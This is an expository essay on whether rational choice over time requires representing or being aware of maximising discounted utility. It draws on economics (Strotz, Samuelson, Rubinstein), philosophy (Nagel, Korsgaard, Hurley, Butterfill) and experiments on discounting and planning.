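# Does rational choice over time require thinking about maximisation?

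## What does it mean to choose rationally over time?

Intertemporal choice is choice between options whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Someone with a free afternoon can go to the gym, which is unpleasant now but benefits them for years, or spend the afternoon on social media and put the gym off until tomorrow. Someone with a pay cheque can spend all of it or save some. Ericson and Laibson (2018) open their survey, *Intertemporal Choice*, with cases like these, and point out that anyone who decides them with any foresight must somehow weigh costs and benefits at one date against those at another.

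In economists' standard account, an agent adds up how good each future period would be, giving less weight to distant periods, and picks the option with the largest sum. This is called maximising total expected discounted utility. Brown (2023), in *Inter-temporal rationality without temporal representation*, describes it as a common and important picture of what rationality over time consists in.

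The picture describes what the agent chooses, but not what the agent has to think. An agent may have to represent the total, or know that it is maximising, for its choices to count as rational, or good choices may be enough. The answer affects how many people count as rational, because hardly anyone thinks about a total when deciding whether to go to the gym.

### The formula and a fork in the road

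Utility, here, is a number for how good a period is for the agent. To get discounted utility, economists multiply the utility of each period by a weight that shrinks with delay, and then add up the results. The weight comes from a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A benefit one period away counts for δ times its full utility, a benefit two periods away for δ² times, and so on:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … = Σ δᵗuₜ

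When outcomes are uncertain, the agent takes the expectation of the sum, E[Σ δᵗuₜ], which is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path gives 5 units of utility at once, while the right path gives 10 units, but only after two further steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the right path is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. This is more than 5, so the agent should go right.

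Which path is better depends on δ. The two are equal when δ² × 10 = 5, or δ ≈ 0.71, and a more impatient agent does better, by its own standard, to take the 5. Risk can also change which path is better. If δ is 0.9 but the 10 has only a 60 per cent chance of being there, the right path has an expected value of 0.6 × 8.1 = 4.86, so the left path is better.

Utility is distinct from money, and a person can discount the two at different rates. Frank Ramsey argued in 1928, in a passage that Ericson and Laibson quote, that a person who can borrow and lend at a given interest rate must discount money at that rate, whatever her discount factor for pleasures and pains.

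The formula is also more restrictive than it looks. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) observe in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that it treats the utility of each period as independent of what happens in the others, so a preference for Thai over Italian food tonight cannot depend on having eaten Italian last night. The formula also represents several psychological motives with a single number, δ. A century before the formula appeared, the economist John Rae had explained saving by separate motives, including the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure.

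### Keeping to a plan

People make plans and can reconsider them as time passes. Dynamic consistency means carrying out an earlier plan when its time comes, unless new information has arrived. For example, a runner who planned to run on Tuesday is still consistent if she stays at home because she has twisted her ankle, since the injury is new information, but she is inconsistent if the only change is that Tuesday has arrived.

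Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps re-evaluating her plan will go on confirming it. The answer depends on the ratios between the weights she gives to utility at different times. Write λ(d) for the weight on utility d years away, with λ(0) = 1. In 1956, a person dividing her consumption between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). When 1957 arrives, she compares λ(0) with λ(1). For her to make the same division both times, λ(2)/λ(1) must equal λ(1)/λ(0), so λ(2) must be the square of λ(1). The same reasoning for later years gives the weights 1, k, k², k³ and so on, where k = λ(1), which is constant discounting, the kind with a single δ.

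One step before the fork, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the left path at 4.5 and the right path at 7.29. On arrival, the values are 5 and 8.1. Both have grown in the same proportion, so their ranking cannot change.

Now give the agent a present bias, the most common alternative in behavioural economics. Ericson and Laibson write it with an extra factor β, smaller than 1, on everything that is not immediate:

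U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is still 0.9. One step before the fork, the left path is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 and the right path is worth 0.5 × 0.729 × 10, or about 3.65, so the agent plans to go right. At the fork, the 5 is immediate and isn't multiplied by β, while the right path is worth 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05. The agent therefore goes left, even though it has learned nothing new since it made the plan.

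Strotz's result holds for weights that depend on delay, but weights that depend on the calendar date do not make choices inconsistent over time. A man may especially want champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as strong in March as it is the day before. Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* later extended the analysis to agents whose discounting changes with their age.

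Strotz did not think a person was irrational just because he was at odds with his later self, so long as he took the conflict into account beforehand. Such a person can commit himself in advance, as Strotz did by taking his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, though this meant forgoing interest. Or he can give up on plans he will not follow and pick the best of those he will.

According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophy preprint, later theorists came within a few decades to regard constant discounting as the only rational kind, because anyone who discounts differently may reverse her preferences and so be open to exploitation. (Not discounting at all, which Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls favoured, counts as constant discounting with a factor of 1.) But the preprint also identifies a gap in this argument. In the usual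 experiment, people choose between $100 now and $120 in a week, and then between $100 in a year and $120 in a year and a week. Many take the $100 in the first choice and the $120 in the second, which a constant discounter would not do. However, they make both choices on the same day, so they have not reversed their preferences. They would do so only if, once the year had passed, they refused to wait the extra week.

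Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed experiments that could distinguish consistency over time from constant discounting. Constant discounting requires that, for rewards of given sizes, a person's ranking depend only on the time between them, not on how far away both are. At least half of the subjects were consistent over time, but about a quarter of those subjects violated this requirement. About half of the inconsistent subjects met it. So how a person discounts on a single day is a poor guide to whether she will keep to her plans.

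Some sensible preferences also violate constant discounting. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not two days in a row. She had none yesterday, so she wants one today. She expects to drink wine nine days from now, so she wants none on the tenth day. When that day comes, she will still want none. Dynamic consistency is therefore a more plausible requirement of rationality than constant discounting, and several philosophers, including Craig Callender, have challenged constant discounting as a norm.

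### Samuelson's warning

Paul Samuelson, who put the discounted-sum formula into general use with a five-page note in 1937, did not believe that people follow it. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson's real aim was to measure utility. He wanted to work out a person's utility function from the way she spreads her income over time. To do that he had to assume that she was maximising something, and he chose the discounted sum. Towards the end of the note he called it "completely arbitrary to assume that the individual behaves so as to maximize" a sum of this form. He also disavowed any connection between this utility and welfare, so he was not telling people how they ought to choose.

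Economists adopted the formula anyway. No experiment had shown it to be true, so Frederick and colleagues attributed its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula.

In a footnote, Fievet notes that Samuelson left open whether the agent has the discounted total in mind when she chooses, or whether only the economist has it in mind when describing her.

### What "she maximises" can mean

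Suppose a saver pays 300 into a pension every month, exactly the amount that maximises her discounted utility. Saying that she maximises over time could mean any of four things.

Choosing rationally over time could simply mean that her choices match those a maximiser would make. She would then count as choosing rationally even if she paid in 300 because her father did, and he happened to choose the right amount. This is as-if maximisation, which puts no condition on what produces the choice.

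It could mean that some process inside her estimates the total. She has never done the sum, but years of lean and comfortable months have left her uneasy at the thought of paying in less, and the more she would lose overall, the more uneasy she feels. This feeling guides her choices, though she could not say what it measures or use it for anything else.

It could mean that she explicitly represents the total and uses it. An explicit representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the agent can use in reasoning or control. She considers the years ahead, gives the distant ones less weight, works out a total for each plan and chooses the plan with the highest. If her employer offers a different scheme, she can work out its total too.

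Or it could mean that she is aware that she is maximising. She then also has a thought about herself, that by paying in 300 she is getting as much utility over time as she can. A saver can do the sums without having this thought. She may work through them as a drill she once learned, thinking only about the plans and not about what she is doing in choosing between them.

These do not form a series in which each includes the one before. Suppose the saver does the sum, makes an arithmetic mistake and pays in 100. She has explicitly represented a total and used it, but her choice is not the one a maximiser would make. She may even be convinced that she is maximising, but she cannot be aware that she is, because nobody can be aware of something that is not so.

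Much disagreement about decision theory comes from people reading "maximises" in different ways. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers tend to adopt the mentalistic reading, and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people decide, but that theorists need the behaviouristic one to set norms. On the behaviouristic reading, the saver who copies her father maximises just as much as the one who does the sums.

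### A total is not a timetable

An agent can represent a total over time without representing time. Suppose that, at the fork, the agent has stored one number for the right path, 8.1. That number fits 10 units after two steps, 9 units after one step, or 8.1 units at once, so nobody could recover the delay from the number alone.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, make the same point about reinforcement learning, in which a learner discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The standard form combines all expected future reward into a single value, and a high value can mean a small reward soon or a large one much later. A research group at Indiana University is building models that instead represent expected reward along a timeline, reasoning that knowing a reward is coming is different from knowing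 when.

The stored number does depend on timing. It would have been 7.29 if the 10 units had been three steps away. Philosophers call this sensitivity to time, meaning that behaviour or internal states vary with when things happen without representing when they happen. Temporal representation requires more, namely mental representation whose content is about time, such as "before", "after" or a duration. Brown holds that, given this distinction, an agent could be rational over time without temporal representation.

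The reverse is also possible. The saver may know that her pension starts in 22 years and that she will have paid off the car long before then, yet never have added anything up.

### The awareness requirement

The strongest condition someone might place on the saver is the awareness requirement: a person chooses rationally over time only if she is aware that she is maximising her utility over time. The saver who copies her father fails it, as do the one who goes by her unease and the one who runs through the sums as a drill.

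The obvious objection is that people seldom think this way. Consciously following the standard theory would be very demanding. Offered the chance to give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years, a person would have to work out her best plan for all future consumption with the offer and her best plan without it, then compare the two. Frederick and colleagues find this compelling as an ideal, but say that it "may be too difficult to actually do", since people may not have well-formed plans, or may be unwilling to revise them at every choice. They add that people who depart from the formula do not generally regard the departure as an error, which suggests that many never held it as a standard. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) reviews three decades of further evidence and concludes that treating individuals as utility maximisers is at odds with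 both how humans decide and what they decide.

If the objection is right about people, anyone who accepts the awareness requirement has to say that rational choice over time is rare, and that most people who save sensibly for their old age are not choosing rationally over time. How rare it is depends on what counts as awareness. Almost nobody meets the requirement if it demands a thought present at the moment of choice, but many more people might if it is enough that the saver would recognise what she is doing if asked.

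## Why might rational choice over time require knowing that one is maximising?

The most persuasive example in support of the awareness requirement is a saver who pays 300 a month into a pension because her father did. She chooses exactly as a maximiser would, but it seems wrong to say she is choosing rationally over time, because she would be paying in 100 if her father had.

### Right by accident

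Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, made the general point in 1997 that doing what gets you what you want is not rational unless you yourself connect the want with the action. She imagines a man who, whenever he wants a drink, puts a coin in anything he believes is a pencil sharpener. This is clearly irrational. But conditioning could just as easily have given him the habit of putting coins in drinks machines. He would then get his drink, but Korsgaard denies that he would be any more rational, because he would have played no part in connecting what he wants with what he does.

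A defender of the awareness requirement can argue from cases like these. A person deserves credit for choosing rationally only if it is no accident that she chose as she should. If she does not know that a choice maximises her utility over time, it does so only by accident. So anyone who chooses rationally over time must know that she is maximising.

The weak point is the inference that someone who does not know she is maximising can only do so by accident. The saver who goes by her unease has no idea that she is maximising, but if a change in the scheme made low contributions more costly, she would feel worse about them and pay in more. She therefore pays in the right amount because it is right, and not by accident.

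Experimenters can test for this kind of link without asking what anyone is aware of. Susan Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes experiments in which rats try to get food by approaching the place where it usually arrives and by pressing a lever. If approaching prevents the food from arriving, the rats approach anyway. But if pressing the lever stops producing food, they press it less. Their lever-pressing therefore depends on whether it works, though few people would say that the rats know they are maximising anything.

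Knowing that one is maximising does not by itself stop it from being an accident. Suppose a financial adviser tells the copying saver that 300 happens to be the best amount for her. She now knows that she is maximising. But if she would have gone on paying in 300 whatever the adviser said, she is as lucky as she was before. The advice makes her more rational only if different advice would have led her to pay in a different amount. The argument therefore supports requiring a dependable link between what is best and what she chooses, and awareness is one of several ways to provide that link.

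### One's own future

Thomas Nagel took a different approach in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which includes a chapter on prudence and identity over time. He argued against the view that only present desires give a person reasons to act. On that view, a woman of 30 who does not care about her old age has no reason to save for it, even if she knows she will care a great deal at 70.

Nagel held that reasons are more general than this. As Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he thought that a reason for doing something on one occasion must be able to hold on other occasions too, perhaps as a reason for doing other things. If the woman will have reason to buy food at 70, she has reason at 30 to do what will let her buy it. Nagel called such reasons timeless. He thought that a person who accepts only reasons dated to the present fails to see herself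 as one person through time. She has no reason to prepare for the future, or to regret later that she didn't.

To avoid this, she must be able to judge her situation without favouring any date. At 30 she can think "I have reason to save now", and at 70 "I had reason to save then". She could state what the two thoughts have in common without using tense. When she grasps it, she regards every stage of her life as equally real and equally hers.

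A second argument for the awareness requirement is that choosing rationally over time means giving one's future interests weight as one's own. Only someone who conceives of herself as persisting through time can do that, so rational choice over time requires a kind of self-awareness.

Piper doubts that the self-conception explains prudence. The woman may be right that she will be the same person at 70 and still not share that person's interests, since people change their minds about important things. And if she does save, a present desire to secure interests that are both present and future would be enough to move her. A follower of Nagel will answer that a person could lack such a desire without making any mistake, whereas imprudence looks like a mistake. The dispute is over whether the woman who ignores her old age is making a mistake or merely wants different things.

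Knowledge raises a further difficulty for the idea that reasons are timeless. Piper imagines a traveller who learns on 15 May that an airline strike is coming. If she has a reason to arrange to travel by land only once she knows about the strike, then her reason isn't timeless. Piper replies that the reason can be timeless even though the traveller gains access to it at a particular time.

Brink, in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), bases his account of prudence on a similar distinction. A woman with a decaying tooth has an objective reason to see a dentist, because the facts favour it, even if she has no idea that anything is wrong. Her subjective reasons depend on what she believes, or could reasonably believe, and Brink ties praise and blame to these. Prudence is primarily a theory of objective reasons, so what it requires of her does not depend on what she is aware of. The credit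 she gets for complying may depend on whether she is aware of the decay, but not on whether she knows that she is maximising.

If Nagel's argument succeeds, it shows that a prudent person must be aware of herself over time, which she can be without ever having added anything up. The argument is also hard to reconcile with discounting. If the stages of her life count because they are all equally real, they should count equally, and the discount factor should be 1. The argument therefore doesn't support requiring savers to know that they are maximising a discounted sum with a factor below 1.

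Nagel has since moved further from any such sum. In *One Life to Lead* (2026), his London Review of Books review of a book by Samuel Scheffler, he writes that leading a life means always being aware of the present as part of an extended history. But he calls it "rationalist folly" to think that a past pain should distress a person as much as a coming one. He thinks she should be aware of her life as a whole and still care about when things happen in it.

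### Acting for a reason

Perhaps acting for a reason always involves awareness. Korsgaard (2008) holds in *Acting for a reason* that when a reason motivates someone, she responds to a consideration and is conscious that her response is appropriate to it. If rational choice is choice for reasons, every rational chooser has some awareness of why her choice makes sense.

The awareness requirement follows only if we add the premise that a person's reason for a rational choice over time is always that it maximises. Korsgaard rejects that premise. In her lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she examines the principle that a rational agent maximises the satisfaction of his own desires. This principle requires more than taking the means to one's ends, though many people who accept it think that is all it requires. Taking the means to one's ends leaves open what those ends should be, whereas maximum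 satisfaction is itself an end. It competes with other ends, because a person may have to give up something she badly wants for a larger total. Whether she should do so is a question about what is good for her, which reasoning about means cannot settle.

Critics may say that a person only "really" wants the things that fit into her maximum, so no conflict arises. Korsgaard finds this hilarious as psychology, since the addict plainly does want the heroin. She also thinks that if it were true, nobody could knowingly violate the principle, which would only describe how people's beliefs affect their wants. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of vinegar, thinking it is vodka, is mistaken but not irrational, because the drink makes sense given what she believes. If people always wanted whatever they believed would maximise their satisfaction, every failure to maximise would be a mistake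 of this sort.

So a saver can satisfy Korsgaard's account of acting for a reason without thinking about a maximum. It is enough for her to think that she will need an income when she is old, and that this is a good reason to save.

Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, requires a less demanding form of self-consciousness than Korsgaard does. Neo-Kantian philosophers tie rationality to a self-consciousness that involves concepts, while their empiricist critics hold that animals can be rational without any self-consciousness. Hegarty takes a position between them, arguing that if animals reason about means in a way that involves individual innovation, they are probably self-conscious. The main example is birds that bend material into hooks. Such a bird has to represent a hook that does not exist yet and combine this with its goal. Hegarty argues that when the individual has come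 up with something new, self-representation without concepts explains this better than mechanisms for usefully combining representations that were built by evolution or some other process of selection.

The less self-consciousness involves, the less it supports the awareness requirement. A bird may represent itself and a hook without representing any total of utility over time. The thesis is also about innovation, so it does not cover a saver who has made the same regular payments for twenty years.

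### Criticising one's own choices

A saver who decides how much to save by how uneasy she feels has no obvious way to check that feeling. Suppose the years that shaped it were unusually lean, so that she now saves far more than she should. To notice this, she must compare her saving with a standard, which she can do only if she represents that standard. If rational agents must be able to find and correct their own errors, then a rational saver must be able to represent the total that makes one plan better than another.

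Both halves of this have some support. Brink points out that when people look back and learn from their failures, they rely on objective reasons, including ones they were unaware of at the time. Some kinds of irrationality also seem to require a standard of one's own. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001), Butterfill describes Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom is irrational because he acts against a consideration that he accepts. He would only have been misguided if he had thought bad driving would impress her, and his action would have been neither rational nor irrational if he had overtaken in a blind frenzy, with no purpose at all. Someone who spends her pension contribution on a holiday that she knows isn't worth it is irrational in the same way as Tom.

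However, much correction happens without anyone consulting a standard. Hurley describes control systems that save time by predicting the feedback from a movement before it arrives. When a prediction is wrong, the system goes back to real feedback and adjusts the part that made the prediction. The person whose arm is moving need not notice. Comfortable months could correct the saver's unease in much the same way, by gradually reducing it.

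A saver might wonder whether she is too impatient, and whether she wants to live by a discount factor of 0.9 a year. Feedback can bring her choices into line with a discount factor, but she can question the factor only if she has in mind the factor itself or some rougher idea of how much she favours the present.

This argument is stronger than the others, but it supports only the claim that the agent must be able to produce an explicit representation when a question comes up. She can still make most of her choices without thinking about the total. The standard also need not be a maximum. For example, she could criticise her contributions because they will leave her unable to heat her house at 70.

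### The regress

Suppose someone insists on the strongest version all the same: an act is rational only if the agent has first judged, rationally, that it maximises her utility over time. Applied to the saver on the first of the month, it works out like this:

1. Paying in 300 is rational only if she first judges that it maximises.
2. Judging is something she does. Comparing the plans properly takes an hour, which she could spend asleep, and the benefits are decades away. She could also settle for a ten-minute estimate. Whether to judge, and for how long, is therefore another choice over time.
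3. By the same rule, spending the hour is rational only if she first judges that this maximises.
4. That judgement takes time too, so she must make another one before it, and another before that.

She can never start, because every judgement has to wait for an earlier one. She needs infinitely many judgements, so if each takes at least a second, no finite amount of time is enough. Suppose instead that the judgement before the hour's work took half an hour, the one before that a quarter of an hour, and so on. The judgements and the work would then fit into two hours, but she would still have no first judgement to begin with. So nobody could meet the requirement in this form, regardless of how often people think about maximising.

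This pattern appears in a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a third, which states that the conclusion follows from the first two. When Achilles does so, the tortoise wants a fourth, stating that the conclusion follows from those three. Anyone who reasons must at some point go from premises to conclusion without first accepting another premise that permits it. Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consider how to act. People can also consider intelligently or stupidly, so to consider intelligently they would first have to consider how to do that.

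Peter Railton raises the same worry about Korsgaard. She thinks that if a belief and a desire merely cause a person to act, the rationality of the action isn't really hers, and that she must also recognise them as a reason. But the recognition could also merely happen in her. Korsgaard replies that someone who recognises a reason is already following a principle, such as taking the means to her ends, and does not have to recognise the principle as well. This stops the regress, but if a person can actively follow a principle without recognising that she is doing so, it is hard to see why she could not respond to a reason in the same way.

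A defender of the awareness requirement might say that only outward acts, like paying into a pension, need a prior judgement, and that judging itself does not. But if the saver can judge rationally without a prior judgement, why can't she pay in 300 rationally without one? And if her judging is not rational, her choice depends on a judgement that is right only by luck, which the requirement was supposed to rule out.

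Dropping the word "first" is more promising. Awareness might accompany a choice, as it does for Korsgaard, or it might consist in what the saver could say if asked. Butterfill describes people who act for reasons in roughly this way. They feel that what they are doing is reasonable and know that they could explain it, even if their reasons are not foremost in their minds. Neither kind of awareness requires an earlier act, so the regress as it stands does not refute this version of the view.

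The problem is that the saver needs some basis for her awareness that she is maximising. If the basis is a calculation, then she also chose to calculate, and her awareness that this was worth an hour of her time needs a basis too. Eventually the basis has to be something other than a calculation, such as a feeling that has proved reliable. If a reliable feeling is good enough there, it could have guided her choice of pension directly.

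### Reasons without reflection

If acting for a reason does not require awareness of the reason, it must require something else that thermostats lack. Hurley's *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) proposes two conditions, which Hurley develops in the later chapter. One is that an animal can try different means to the same end, and use the same means for different ends, depending on what it perceives.

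The other condition, which the thermostat fails, is that the animal can make mistakes. The thermostat has a simple version of the required flexibility, because it adjusts its output to the conditions. But nothing about its workings determines whether it is pursuing one target badly or a different target successfully. Hurley argues that evolution can determine what an animal's behaviour is supposed to achieve, so long as the animal's control over its behaviour is complex and flexible enough. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this, but philosophers find it just as hard to explain how creatures with concepts and language can be mistaken about which rule they are following.

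Hurley does not require an agent to be conscious of the reason it acts for. People sometimes act for their own reasons without being conscious of them, as in self-deception, and she sees no ground for holding animals to a stricter standard.

Nor does Hurley require full conceptual abilities, meaning the ability to take a thought apart and use the pieces in any context. An animal may reason well in one kind of situation and fail in another that has the same logic. Hurley calls these patches of competence "islands of practical rationality", and her best example is a chimpanzee named Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen let Sheba point at one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimp and the other dish to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing at the fuller dish, so she got fewer sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already knew, Sheba immediately began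 pointing at the smaller number. When the sweets came back, she went back to pointing at the fuller dish.

Sheba may have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at a big pile of sweets. Hurley thinks later trials count against this. If so, chimps choosing between real sweets and a numeral should have found the sweets especially hard to resist, since a numeral is not tempting. Yet three of the five did as well as they had with numerals alone.

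People also reason well in some contexts and badly in others. In one task, they see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and must say which ones to turn over to check that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, and 90 to 95 per cent get it wrong. But they do well when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet some requirement, and the task is to catch cheats.

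No subject in these experiments has to weigh a benefit now against a larger one later. The results support the claim that creatures can act for reasons without reflecting on them, but they don't show whether choosing well over time requires something more.

In *Charting control-space*, a comment on Hurley's article, Sterelny agrees that there are many possibilities between intentional agents and machines that respond to stimuli out of habit, but doubts that talk of reasons and intentions is the right way to describe them. People may use such talk mainly to make sense of one another, act together and decide who is responsible for what. Those purposes do not arise with animals, and if the talk is not a good theory of how minds work either, there is little point in extending it to them. Hurley answers that most people in history have lived and worked with animals, and that interpreting them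 is useful even though they do not interpret people in return. If Sterelny is right, there may be better words for what the rats do at the lever, but their pressing would still depend on whether it works, unlike their approach to the food.

Butterfill thinks both sides are right, about different actions. Some purposive actions happen because they are in fact reasonable, and others happen partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Suppose someone sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. She may be trying to reach it in time, or hoping that the driver will see her and wait, and she may well not know which. She has a purpose, and running is a sensible way to achieve it, but she isn't concerned with why it is.

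Butterfill uses experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine to show that unreflective actions can be purposive. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar solution, then gave them an aversion to the solution by making them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, they at first pressed as hard as rats that still liked sugar, and they stopped only after encountering the solution again. If a simple association with the outcome had controlled the pressing, they should have pressed less from the start. Butterfill concludes that the rats were trying to get sugar and had not yet found out that they no longer liked it. He accepts that someone may find a better explanation based on associations, but he thinks the test is informative whatever the result, because an animal could pass it without understanding its reasons.

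On Butterfill's account, the saver who is guided by her unease can act as purposively as the one who does the sums. The awareness requirement generalises to everyone what is true of the second saver.

The regress does not rule out weaker requirements, because an agent can meet them without doing anything beforehand. Her choices should respond to what makes her life go better or worse over time, and keep doing so as circumstances vary. She should also be aiming at something, so that she can fail to achieve it. To criticise her aims as well as pursue them, she must be able to represent them when she needs to.

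The saver who copies her father fails to respond to her own circumstances, whereas the one who goes by her unease does respond, within limits. A rise in her rent or a run of bad months would change how she feels about her contributions. But if her employer offered her a scheme unlike any she had known, she might feel nothing about it either way, and would have to calculate whether to join.

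## How do people actually think when they choose over time?

People often think about the future. In *Frequency, characteristics and functions of future-oriented thoughts in daily life*, D'Argembeau, Renaud and Van der Linden (2011) found that young adults had about sixty thoughts about the future on a typical day, or one every sixteen minutes. Their sample was very small, but larger studies have also found that such thoughts are common. For *Exploring the Use of Experience Sampling to Assess Episodic Thought*, researchers texted 214 people 20 times each over a day or two to find out what they were thinking about. Half of the thoughts were about the present, and more of the rest were about the future than the past.

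Much of this thinking is planning. *On the Nature of Everyday Prospection*, a review of such studies, reports strong support for the view that planning is the most frequent way of imagining particular future events, and that it mostly serves immediate needs and goals. D'Argembeau and colleagues found that thoughts about the near future were more specific than thoughts about the far future, and more often about planning what to do.

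Someone working out how to get to the dentist by four o'clock represents a future event and its time, but she isn't adding anything up. So people seem to represent time often but the total seldom. It is hard to tell how seldom from studies like these, because they count only thoughts that people notice and can report. If a saver's unease about her pension came from an unconscious estimate of what she might lose, she might report that she was worrying about money, or report nothing at all.

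### Doing the sums for retirement

People have more reason to calculate when they decide how much to save for old age than when they decide whether to go to the gym. *Financial Literacy and Planning*, by the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell, reports on a 2004 survey of Americans over 50. Fewer than a third had ever tried to work out how much they needed to save for retirement, and only about two-thirds of those who tried had come up with a plan. The yearly Retirement Confidence Survey, which also covers younger American workers, has usually found that a larger share have tried, between two-fifths and a half.

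Many people therefore do calculate explicitly, at least for a pension, but they may not be calculating a discounted total. A woman who works out how much she needs to save can start from a target income at 70 and work back to a monthly payment. To maximise her utility over time, she would also have to ask whether better holidays at 40 would be worth a slightly poorer old age. She can answer yes to the survey question without having considered that trade-off. People who have never done the sums may still be saving sensibly, because an employer or adviser did the sums for them.

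### Looking ahead to one's own choices

Choosing the best plan also involves predicting what one will do later. Suppose someone can go left, where she will choose between £12 and £1, or right, where she will choose between £9 and £8. If she looks ahead, she can see that she would take the £12, so she should go left. But if she averages the amounts on each side without predicting her later choice, going right looks better, because the average is £8.50 there and £6.50 on the left.

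John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling used this idea in *Do people plan?* (2009), with longer sequences in which chance also played a part. They chose payoffs that would show whether a participant was looking ahead, whatever her attitude to risk, as long as she preferred better prospects to worse ones. More than half of the participants did not seem to be looking ahead, even when they had to commit to their later move in advance or when a different person made that move.

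Nobody in this experiment had to wait long for anything, so impatience cannot explain the result. People may look ahead better in familiar situations, as when they leave the credit card at home before a night out. But the standard theory requires much more foresight than this experiment did. If most people do not look two moves ahead when the amounts are in front of them, they are unlikely to plan all their future consumption whenever someone offers them money.

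### Two ways to choose between $42.40 and $48.80

In most experiments on intertemporal choice, people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. For example, in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017) offered people $42.40 today or $48.80 in four weeks.

One way to decide is to evaluate each option separately. Suppose a person can have $42.40 today or $48.80 in four weeks. She has a discount factor of 0.96 a week and treats each dollar as a unit of utility. The $42.40 is immediate, so it counts in full. The $48.80 is worth 0.96⁴ × 48.80, or about $41.45, so she takes the money today. If her weekly discount factor had been above about 0.966, she would have waited.

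Another way is to compare the amounts with each other and the delays with each other, without working out a value for either option. The later option pays $6.40 more and arrives four weeks later. She waits if the extra money seems worth the extra time, and otherwise takes the money today.

The two procedures can easily agree about this pair, but they respond differently when the pair changes. If we multiply both sums by ten, the person who evaluates each option separately weighs $424 today against a later sum she values at about $414, so she still takes the money today. The person who compares the options sees an extra $64 for waiting four weeks, which may well seem worth it. If we instead delay both original options by a year, constant discounting leaves their ranking unchanged. But someone who compares them is choosing between waits of 52 and 56 weeks, which may seem much the same, so she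 may go by the money and choose the larger sum.

People tend to be more patient when the sums are larger and when both dates are further away, but this does not show that they are comparing. Hyperbolic discounting, on which a given extra wait matters less the further off it is, can also explain why people are more patient about distant dates. (The present-bias formula with β and δ is a simplified version of it.) If utility is not proportional to money, discounting can explain the effect of larger sums as well.

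Ramsey's point about borrowing applies here too. Waiting four weeks earns 15 per cent, so anyone who can borrow for less than that should wait, whatever her own discount factor. Yet people regularly demand very high returns before they will wait for money. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question why people do this if impatience is about when they consume, not when they get paid.

### Thirty-nine cents a day

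Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, proposed a procedure people might use to compare two amounts available at different dates. A person first checks whether one option is both larger and sooner, and if so, chooses it. Otherwise, she asks whether the two amounts are similar and whether the two dates are similar. If only the dates are similar, she chooses the larger amount, and if only the amounts are similar, she chooses the earlier one. If neither applies, she uses some other criterion, which Rubinstein leaves open.

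Rubinstein tested this against discounting in the autumn of 2002 by giving each of 456 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton one of two questions. Some were asked to choose between $467.00 on 17 June 2004 and $607.07 on 17 June 2005, and 55 per cent of them chose to wait the extra year. The others were asked to choose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 on 17 June 2005, and 54 per cent of them chose not to wait the extra day.

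Neither constant nor hyperbolic discounting fits these answers. Suppose a student will not wait a day for 39 cents in June 2005. On either theory, she should be at least as unwilling to do so at any earlier date, because earlier dates are closer to the present. She would therefore want more than 365 × $0.39 = $142.35 to wait the whole year, but she is offered only $140.07. (This assumes that an extra dollar is worth no more to her when she has more dollars.) So at least 54 per cent should have refused to wait the year, but only 45 per cent did.

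Rubinstein's explanation is that $467.00 and $467.39 are so similar that students ignored the difference and took the money a day sooner. But 16 June and 17 June are also similar, so the explanation works only if students found a day more noticeable than 39 cents. The theory is hard to refute if we can decide afterwards what people found similar. The gap between the two groups' answers is also fairly small, and since each student answered only one question, the experiment did not show that any individual was inconsistent.

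In another of the experiments, Princeton students chose between $997 on 1 November and $1,000 on 1 December, and 54 per cent took the earlier payment. They also chose between four payments of $997 and four payments of $1,000, with each $997 arriving a month before the matching $1,000. The last pair of payments was the same as in the single choice, and the other three pairs fell earlier in the year. On either theory of discounting, anyone who gives up $3 to get the December payment a month early should do the same for the closer payments. Yet only 34 per cent chose the four early payments. Of the 42 students who answered both questions and took the $997 in the single choice, 19 turned down the early schedule.

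Some of these students may have answered carelessly, or changed their minds in the two weeks between the questions. But only six students switched in the opposite direction, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all the switches. Rubinstein suggests that students facing the schedules compared one whole list of dates with the other, found them similar, and chose based on the money.

### Predicting choices with a formula

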